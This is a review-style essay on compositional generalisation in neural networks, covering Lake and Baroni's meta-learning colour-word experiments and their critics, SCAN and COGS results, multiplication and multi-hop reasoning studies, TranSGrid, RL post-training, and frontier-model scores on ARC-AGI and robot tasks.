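The top six rows are enough to work out the function words. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times. "Zup" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps its two sides, so whatever follows it comes first in the answer.

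The last four rows show how the function words combine. "Blicket kiki fep wif" gives RED RED RED PINK. If "kiki" applied first, "wif" would repeat the pair RED PINK, so "kiki" must apply last.

One of the queries is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". "Gazzer" occurs only by itself in the study examples, like "jump" in the add-jump split. The part before "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and the part after it gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. Swapping them gives the answer, YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN, which has six colours, while the longest answer in the study set has four.

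### The same test for people

Fodor and Pylyshyn had relied on everyday observation to judge what people can do, but Lake and Baroni measured it in 25 people recruited online. The participants learned the function words one at a time, with the study examples left on the screen, and received feedback on those examples but not on the queries. They answered 80.7% of the queries correctly, and 72.5% of those whose answers were longer than any they had studied.

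The best of ten MLC runs answered every query correctly when Lake and Baroni took its most probable response. In their supplementary results, the average run scored 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. To compare MLC with people, they instead sampled the best run's responses according to their probabilities, and it scored 82.4% overall and 77.8% on the longer answers.

MLC's score of 82.4% is close to people's 80.7% partly by design. In training, Lake and Baroni made the target the correct answer 80% of the time and a typical human error the other 20%, roughly matching the human error rate. In some of these errors, every word becomes exactly one colour, even function words. In others, a function word's two arguments swap places. MLC made the first kind of error more often than people did, at 56.3% of its errors compared with 24.4% of theirs.

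Lake and Baroni also calculated how probable each model made the answers that people actually gave. The scores are logarithms, so a score closer to zero means a better prediction:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained only on the 14 study examples | −1,264.7 |
| Symbol system with the correct grammar and random slips | −538.8 |
| MLC trained on correct answers only | −496.9 |
| MLC | −358.1 |
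| Symbol system with the correct grammar and typical human errors | −357.2 |

A symbol system with the right errors built in predicts people's answers as well as MLC does. This experiment therefore shows that a network can model human performance as well as a symbol system can, but it gives no reason to prefer the network.

A second task favoured MLC more clearly. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep fep" and "fep wif", without examples. A version of MLC trained on some participants' guesses predicted the other participants' guesses much better than a symbol system did. The symbol system had three human preferences built in, including one for giving different instructions different meanings. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the symbol system could not learn further patterns from the guesses.

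A stronger sign that the network had learned something general came from tests on 26 function words whose rules did not occur in any training episode. One of these words turns the colours A and B into B B B A B B A B. The versions of MLC that Lake and Baroni tested inferred the rules from examples and applied them to new pairs of colours with over 99% accuracy. All 26 rules produced outputs of eight colours, the longest output length in training.

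### SCAN and COGS with shuffled words

Each of the 100,000 episodes had its own grammar, but SCAN and COGS have only one grammar each, so Lake and Baroni made new languages by shuffling words. For each SCAN episode, they took ten study examples and a query from the split's training set. They shuffled the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" among themselves, and separately shuffled the six actions. For instance, "walk twice" with the answer WALK WALK might become "jump twice" with the answer LOOK LOOK. The other words kept their meanings. The network could answer a query only by using the study examples to work out what the shuffled words meant in that episode.

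At test they left the words alone. In the add-jump test, one of the ten study examples was always "jump" with the answer JUMP, and the others came from the training set. The table compares the share of wrong answers, in per cent, with that of the same kind of transformer without meta-learning:

| Test | Without meta-learning | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add-jump | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
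| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, 18 lexical gaps | 6.08 | 0.87 |
| SCAN, length split | – | 100 |
| COGS, three structural gaps | – | 100 |

MLC thus solved the test that had started the debate, using an ordinary transformer and no pretraining. But the shuffling supplied some of the solution. The 2018 networks failed on "jump" without having learned that it is like the other verbs, and swapping "jump" with "walk" teaches that. The swap also puts "jump" into combinations such as "jump twice", which the split was meant to withhold. As Lake and Baroni describe the procedure, the two shuffles could occasionally line up and produce "jump twice" with the answer JUMP JUMP. Patel and colleagues' objection to Andreas's recombined examples therefore has some force here too, but less than it had against Andreas, because the meanings change in almost every episode and the network gains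 nothing by memorising any one of them.

The network needed more help with COGS. Lake and Baroni sorted the vocabulary into classes, including 406 common nouns and 103 proper nouns, and shuffled words only within a class. They also occasionally turned a common noun into a proper noun and removed the article before it, so that the network could practise switching between phrases like "the cookie" and names like "John". They did not tell the network which output symbol belonged to which word. They argue that a learner could plausibly discover the classes from how words occur in text, but in this experiment they supplied the classes themselves.

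The gain on COGS as a whole is also smaller than the lexical result suggests. Each of the 21 kinds of gap has the same number of test sentences, so scoring 99.13% on 18 of them and 0% on the other three averages out to 85%. Csordás and colleagues had reached 81% without meta-learning.

MLC got every command in the length split wrong, along with every COGS sentence that had a new structure. Lake's 2019 network had scored 16.64% on the length split. That network had been trained to go from short commands to longer ones, whereas shuffling words gives no training in length or structure. In the colour task, MLC did produce answers longer than its study examples, because its training episodes had often required this. Lake and Baroni inferred that suitable training might also lead to productivity, but left this to future work.

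More generally, they wrote that MLC succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike the study examples within that episode. It does not handle kinds of generalisation that it was not trained on. One of their experiments, for example, tested the assumption that a new word has a new meaning, which people usually make but relax when the examples contradict it. People followed the assumption in 68% of their answers, and a version of MLC not trained on these questions followed it in 98%.

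### What the critics tested

Lake and Baroni presented their results as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Two groups then examined the trained networks Lake and Baroni had published and concluded that the challenge remained.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) begins with the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had used to check the network on new grammars. Lake and Baroni counted a grammar as new if its exact set of rules had not occurred in training. But when Woydt and colleagues ignored the particular words and colours, they found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a set of three operations that had already appeared in training. The network could therefore have memorised those sets and needed only to infer which word stood for which operation.

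Memorising can't be the whole explanation. An average MLC run answered 95.3% of the validation queries correctly. Even if it got everything right in the 179 familiar episodes (89.5% of the total), it must have answered at least 55% of the queries in the other 21 correctly, assuming all episodes count equally. The results on the 26 new rules also suggest that it did more than memorise. Lake and Baroni had also excluded the grammar of the human test from training, including any version with different words or colours.

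The individual errors are harder to explain away. Woydt and colleagues ran each query ten times and found three episodes in which the network was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst episode, one function word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", and the network kept treating the first as if it meant "thrice". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", but several other examples made clear what the word for "thrice" meant, so a careful reader could have told the two apart.

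In another episode, Woydt and colleagues wrote their own queries, some of which allowed more than one grouping of the words. The network consistently chose a grouping that Lake and Baroni had not intended, which is a reasonable kind of error. But it also made mistakes on queries for which both groupings give the same answer, so the choice of grouping cannot explain them. Woydt and colleagues consider these mistakes more serious. They accept that a learner may consistently apply a wrong assumption, but argue that a systematic learner should not make errors that follow from no assumption.

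Judging by its file name, the network they tested was probably the one trained to make human-like errors 20% of the time. That would account for some wrong answers, but not 59%.

Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided this difficulty by testing the network that was trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar and study examples of the human test, generated 100 new queries at random, and ran each query with every assignment of words and colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. For the other 24, its success depended on the assignment, although the assignment makes no difference to the rules.

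Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one pattern, which in the version above would be "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". It differs by one word from a query in the original test that the network could answer, "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The network could get the original query right by accident, because the answer is six GREENs however the words are grouped. With "dax" first, the order matters, and the correct answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. They found that the network gave the correct answer under 46% of the assignments. Accuracy was 62% when the word seen only in isolation was assigned green and 16% when it was assigned yellow.

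Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the trouble, so they shuffled the examples and ran the pattern again:

| Answer | Fixed order (%) | Shuffled order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 64 |
| Fits another grouping of the words | 24 | 22 |
| Fits no grouping | 30 | 14 |

Lake was partly right, since shuffling halved the number of answers that fit no grouping. But yellow remained the hardest colour, at 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas also concluded that a systematic learner should not depend on the order of its examples. The network had trained on examples in random order, so a fixed order was not a new kind of input.

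They then replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, function words had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less accurately towards the upper end, where it had seen fewer rules, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times. It also failed with a function word that leaves its colour unchanged, which amounts to the identity function Marcus had used in the 1990s. For rules outside the training range, it could not even copy an answer already in its study examples.

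The failure at nine is not very surprising, because the network had never written an answer of more than eight colours, and nearly every small network before it had also failed on longer outputs. In a more revealing test, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produce four colours but kept those that produce three or five. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had written answers of that length and longer. Together with the success on the 26 new rules, this suggests that MLC learns to arrange colours in new orders within the output lengths it was trained on, but does not learn repetition as an operation that works for any number.

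The random queries are weaker evidence than the repetition tests. Lake and Baroni chose the study examples to settle how function words combine in their own ten queries, so some of the random ones may be ambiguous. Nobody tested people on the random queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that people might show the same pattern, though they strongly doubt it, and they argue that the burden of proof lies with the defenders of MLC. Their doubt seems well founded for "four times", since it is hard to imagine a person who can learn "three times" and "five times" from examples but not "four times".

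Lake and Baroni had already stated limits that account for many of these failures. An episode with a rule of a length that MLC has not practised is unlike the training episodes, so by their account MLC should not be expected to handle it. That defence does not cover the 25 queries that always failed, or the difference between yellow and green, because those tests used familiar words, colours and study examples. The defence also makes the achievement narrower than the title of the 2023 paper suggests.

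### Does practice count?

Irie and Lake (2024) later gave a fuller defence of the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that standard training does not reward the behaviour that critics then test. For example, a network that learns two tasks in turn may forget the first because training on the second rewards only success on that task and does not penalise forgetting. Similarly, nothing in the add-jump training set rewards a network for combining a word it has seen only by itself with other words. Researchers have usually responded by designing architectures that favour the right behaviour indirectly. Irie and Lake propose training for the behaviour itself, and they think the lack of such practice led researchers to underestimate networks.

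This is a good explanation of the 2018 failure, and MLC's result on the same split supports it. It is less clear that the explanation answers the critics. If a network needs practice with every kind of generalisation, down to repeating a colour four times, it has learned separate skills rather than a general ability to combine parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas also note that the human participants had no such practice in the experiment. They regard MLC as a kind of pretraining, because the network's connections never change once it is given a new language. The network therefore cannot learn a word outside its small vocabulary, unlike other forms of meta-learning, which can do so by continuing to train. Lake and Baroni concede that it cannot produce new symbols, and suggest adding a mechanism that copies them from the study examples.

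Russin and colleagues describe the same facts more favourably. They distinguish two kinds of learning in a network trained this way. Slow learning changes the network's connections and, as critics have long said, generalises well only to cases like those in training. Fast learning takes place in the network's activity as it reads the study examples. In MLC, slow learning builds the capacity for fast learning. Every query requires a new combination, but training has made the task of handling new combinations familiar. Slow learning can therefore produce compositional fast learning without being compositional itself.

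They conclude that such results "cast doubt" on the prediction that networks would never generalise systematically, and that networks have plausibly overcome this half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They leave open the other half, that a successful network may merely implement a symbol system, until researchers have looked inside the networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas reject even the first conclusion and add that MLC does nothing to explain why minds are systematic.

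The two groups are partly judging different predictions. The add-jump result refutes the forecast that standard networks could not combine a newly learned word with familiar ones. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected arbitrary gaps in what a network can do, and a network that handles green better than yellow has gaps of that kind.

Russin and colleagues suggest that people, too, may generalise only in areas they have practised. They cite studies in which children become better at combining rules with age, and others in which adults fail to extend a motor skill beyond the conditions they trained in. Lake and Baroni likewise suggest that children may sharpen their skills by continually learning new words, although they do not think a child's experience resembles 100,000 artificial grammars. The idea is difficult to test because researchers cannot easily establish that a task is unlike anything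 an adult has encountered.

Large language models offer a different kind of test. Irie and Lake, like Russin and colleagues, think that predicting the next word in varied text gives a model some of the same practice, since text constantly introduces new terms and then uses them. If so, a language model might manage the colour task without any special training. In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried this with two OpenAI models, averaging over ten assignments of words and colours:

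| Model and prompt | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, all queries together, examples sorted by length of answer | 58 |
| GPT-4, one query at a time, examples sorted | 39 |
| GPT-4, all queries together, random order | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, examples sorted | 27 |
| GPT-3.5, random order | 17 |

The best condition made the task easier, because sorting the queries as well as the examples gave hints about the length of each answer. Adding five solved practice episodes to the prompt did not help, and GPT-4 then scored at most 33%. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence that broad training on text is not enough to produce systematic behaviour.

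But these prompts called for an immediate answer and showed no intermediate steps, and when GPT-4 answered one query at a time, its answers were limited to 32 tokens. On SCAN, Zhou and colleagues had greatly improved an older model's score by having it work in steps. Lake and Baroni expected that better prompts or later models might do better. Their scores describe what two models from 2023 could do when they answered immediately.

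## Which new combinations networks still get wrong

GPT-4 also struggled with multiplication, whose rules people learn at school. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that it multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at problems like those in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working.

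To explain this, Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into a graph of small steps. For 7 × 49, the steps include multiplying 7 by 9, carrying the 6 and multiplying 7 by 4. On new problems, the chains of steps behind a model's correct answers had appeared in training much more often than those behind its wrong answers. On one size of problem missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of old calculations and had not learned the method.

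They also argued that errors build up in long problems. Let sₙ be the chance that a calculation is still correct after n steps, ε the chance of an error at each step, and c the chance that a calculation which has gone wrong comes right again at the next. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) × sₙ₋₁ + c

If ε is 1% and c is zero, at most 37% of calculations are correct after 100 steps, and almost none after 500. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is very small, since a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. But a model that checks its work can also recover by correcting its mistakes. If c is 9%, the same formula allows about 90% of calculations to be correct, however long they are. The argument therefore applies to models that never correct themselves, and developers have since trained reasoning models to correct their own mistakes.

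Long multiplication has remained hard for some models. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures the size of a problem by its number of digits times its number of non-zero digits. The tested models' accuracy fell sharply as this product grew and was often near zero above 100. The models could read the numbers more than 99% of the time, so the difficulty was in the calculation.

Dziri and colleagues measured how familiar each chain of steps was but did not vary it, so they could not show that familiarity caused the successes. More recent studies control exactly which combinations a network is trained on.

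### When a new combination gives an old result

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply several functions in turn to a string of letters. For example, one function sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels and a third gives the most frequent letter. They tested the models on the same functions in orders that had not occurred in training.

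Applying two functions in a new order sometimes gives the same result. The most frequent letter in "banana" is "a", and the vowel filter keeps it. Filtering first leaves "aaa", whose most frequent letter is also "a". With "apple" the order matters. The most frequent letter is "p", which the vowel filter removes, leaving nothing. Filtering first leaves "ae", and the next function breaks the tie alphabetically, giving "a". The two orders agree on every word whose most frequent letter is a vowel.

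Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences of functions composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set. They measure how much of a test is new in this sense with the share

δ = (test sequences equivalent to at least one training sequence) / (all test sequences)

Because many sequences agree on only some inputs, the researchers compared each pair on 1,000 random strings. They linked any two that agreed at least 1% of the time and treated all the sequences joined by such links as one class. They then varied δ for sequences of six functions. These are the scores of networks trained only on final outputs:

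| Test sequences with an equivalent in training (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 22.0 |
| 70 | 44.9 |
| 100 | 78.2 |

With these functions, equivalence is hard to separate from other kinds of similarity. For instance, the sequences in a class often end with the same functions, so withholding a class also withholds those endings.

Another experiment avoided the problem because no two sequences of functions gave the same results. Each function replaced every letter with another according to its own random table. Networks trained only on final outputs got every new sequence wrong, even those with just two functions, although they could apply the training sequences to new strings. Their scores became almost perfect when the researchers added a function that does nothing. "Do nothing, A, B" is equivalent to "A, do nothing, B", so a network that had learned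 one could answer the other. Padding short sequences in this way can therefore make networks appear to handle new combinations when they can't.

Networks trained to write down each function's result were nearly perfect on the random tables, with or without padding. They had to apply only one function at a time, much as in least-to-most prompting. The networks in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments generalised without writing intermediate results, but their tasks added modules together. In Pruthi's tasks, each function takes the previous function's output as its input, which may be why writing intermediate results mattered much more there.

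Writing out the steps did not protect a network from changes in where the functions appeared. Pruthi and colleagues call this factor module coverage and measure the shift between training and test as

D = (1/k) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pⱼ(i) × log(pⱼ(i) / qⱼ(i))

where k is the number of positions in a sequence, pⱼ(i) is the share of test sequences with function i in position j, and qⱼ(i) is the same share in training. Suppose there are two functions, and "sort" comes first in 10% of training sequences but 90% of test sequences. The inner sum for that position is then 1.76, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the shares were equal, and infinite if "sort" never came first in training.

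Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, whether or not the networks wrote out their steps. A similar measure covers neighbouring pairs of functions. SCAN's add-jump split is an extreme case.

Pruthi and colleagues also looked for the effect of equivalence in a pretrained model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model had to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark that has several programs for each problem, written differently but meant to give the same results. They chose nine problems with six programs each and fine-tuned the model on other problems, sometimes adding four of the six programs for some or all of the nine. Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when the model had trained on their equivalents, and barely improved otherwise. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not change this pattern.

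The case study is much less controlled than the experiments with letters. Programs for the same problem may have more in common than their results, and nobody can be sure what was in Llama's pretraining data. Pruthi and colleagues therefore do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

### Joining facts without writing anything down

A language model that must answer at once is in much the same position as a network trained only on final outputs. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked them questions that required combining two facts, without letting them write out their reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real.

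In their work on grokking, He and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the way standard transformers store facts. A transformer's early layers compute that Barack's wife is Michelle. Its later layers would then have to look up when Michelle was born, but they have not learned to start from a result the early layers have just computed. A transformer that reuses the same layers can apply them again to look up the second fact.

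Larger models have improved at this, though no change of that kind is known. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* tested models on facts they had already learned, with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

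### Following a plan and finding one

A SCAN command such as "jump around left twice" specifies the actions, their order and the number of repetitions, so a network only has to carry out the plan. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduces a task called TranSGrid, in which the network must find the plan itself.

The network receives a six-by-six board of digits and a target board, and must output a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move can shift the digits along a row or column, swap two neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a two-by-two block. There are 86 moves, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ series of one to nine moves. Any series that produces the target counts as correct.

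The moves also interact more than SCAN's actions do. In SCAN, "jump" adds JUMP to the answer whatever came before it, but on the board a later move can undo or hide an earlier one. Qi and colleagues deliberately included groups of three to five moves that largely cancel out, so a long series may change only a few digits. A network that has learned how such groups behave can recognise their effect in a new problem.

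Seven transformers were trained from scratch on 30 million examples with one to nine moves. The table shows the percentage of problems the largest one solved. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if any of eight answers works.

| Test | One answer | Eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| TranSGrid | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| TranSGrid, hardest part (9 to 12 moves) | 15.8 | 21.3 |
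| TranSGrid, with moves on separate parts of the board | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| TranSGrid, with all but the last move given | 65.3 | 78.4 |

Most of the hardest problems are longer than anything in training, but length does not explain the whole gap. The network solved only 54% of problems with five to eight moves, which is well within the training range. When the researchers kept the moves from affecting one another, it did about as well as on the ordinary test, even though the series were just as long. Interaction between moves therefore seems to account for most of the difficulty. Some of the difficulty may also come from what the training data covered, since the same procedure produced the training data and the ordinary test, but not TranSGrid.

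Qi and colleagues also made the task more like SCAN by giving the network every move except the last. They conclude that naming the actions brings performance back to roughly the level of the ordinary test, but this is true only when the network gets eight attempts. With one attempt, the largest network reached 65.3%, still 14 points short of the ordinary test. Eight attempts are also generous when a single move is missing and there are only 86 to choose from.

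The result still shows that finding a plan is harder than following one, because the score rose by ten points even with one answer. But a network that has all the earlier moves and still gets the last one wrong has probably failed to track the board. Part of its difficulty is therefore carrying out a plan, which SCAN does test.

### Practising the parts or the whole

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a network on individual steps is enough for it to combine them. The steps were operations on lists and other data structures. For example, inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might then delete position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

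Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, one on single operations and the other on whole tasks, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on single operations usually improved at them but gained little on whole tasks. The copy trained on whole tasks improved at those and did about as well as the first copy on single operations. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

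The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. Both copies could do nearly all the single operations, so a lack of basic skill cannot explain the gap. As whole tasks grew longer, accuracy soon fell to almost zero for the copy trained on single operations. The other copy did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

The team explained the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model fails at whole tasks:

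failure rate on whole tasks ≤ C × error rate on single operations

Each situation that can arise during a task has a ratio, which is the number of times it is expected to arise divided by its share of the single-operation training examples. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the model makes errors on 1% of single operations. If situations appear in the training examples in the same proportions as in the task, C is 30 and the model fails on at most 30% of tasks. But if one situation makes up 10% of the steps and only 1% of the training examples, C is at least 300, and the bound guarantees nothing. A low error rate on single operations is therefore not enough unless the training examples also cover the situations in the task well.

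Transfer from whole tasks to single operations is easier because every whole task begins with a single operation. A model that often gets the first operation wrong cannot do well on whole tasks unless it recovers from the mistake.

These results fit Irie and Lake's argument that networks need to practise the behaviour researchers want from them. But training on whole tasks brought only modest gains on tasks that needed new skills, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into operations on data.

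The kind of training matters too. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions did well on problems of familiar sizes, but on larger problems they did much worse than models trained by reinforcement learning. *Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a related gap of 47 percentage points in combining facts between a model trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers and one trained to imitate that model's written reasoning, although both knew the individual facts equally well.

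### Frontier models on new combinations

Most of the networks in these controlled studies are tiny. Pruthi's main experiments used transformers with three layers, and the largest TranSGrid network had 88 million parameters. All of these networks learned from scratch. A 12-layer version of Pruthi's network and a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters showed similar effects, but both are also far smaller than the leading models. Concluding from these failures that the largest models have the same limits would repeat the inference that many researchers drew from SCAN in 2018.

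Tests of the largest models have already overturned one such conclusion. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced puzzles in which a solver must infer the rules that change one coloured grid into another. Its designers wanted to test deeper compositional generalisation, so many puzzles require applying several rules at once or in sequence. As far as the designers knew, every puzzle was new.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, cites early scores of 54% for the best commercial system and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. These were well below scores on the previous version of the test, and the survey took the decline as evidence of "fundamental limitations in compositional reasoning". By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. In November GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%.

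ARC-AGI-3, the next version, is more like TranSGrid. It consists of games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal as well as find a plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score depended on its harness, the program that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The model scored 62.7% when the harness kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also kept the model's earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 later reached 100%.

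In runs of the second kind, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

These scores show that frontier models can combine rules in unfamiliar puzzles and games. But the scores cannot show how far the models can go beyond their training, because it may have included similar puzzles. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks lack.

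Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, still consider even frontier models unreliable at recombining what they have learned. Some of the work they cite for this dates from 2022 and 2023. In their own experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones.

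The model's gains on short tasks largely carried over to long ones when a harness kept the long text outside the prompt and let the model pass short pieces to copies of itself. Each copy saw only a small, familiar problem. In least-to-most prompting, people had shown the model how to split a task, but here the model learned to do so through reinforcement learning. It could also reuse a way of splitting on a different subject. For example, after learning to rank texts by writing style, it could apply the same method to ranking mathematics problems.

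Weaker models have more trouble when many familiar parts occur together. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tested two models on web pages that combine simple components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, success fell from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini and from 85% to 19% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. If each component had carried its own constant risk of error, the models would still have scored about 92% and 65% with eight, so combining more components made them harder to handle.

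Robots show a similar contrast. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes four models trained to move objects in a simulation. They succeeded 89% to 97% of the time on six combinations of object and destination they had seen demonstrated, but 2% to 51% of the time on five new combinations of the same objects and destinations.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compared two trained robot policies with a frontier model that controlled the robot directly. The task was to put a bookmark and then a pen on an open book. The policies' training had included putting a bookmark on a book and a pen in a holder, but never a pen on a book. Both policies failed all ten attempts, often by stopping after the bookmark or moving the pen first. The frontier model succeeded all ten times without a demonstration. The pilot had only one task, so it doesn't show how often either kind of system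 would succeed on other new combinations.
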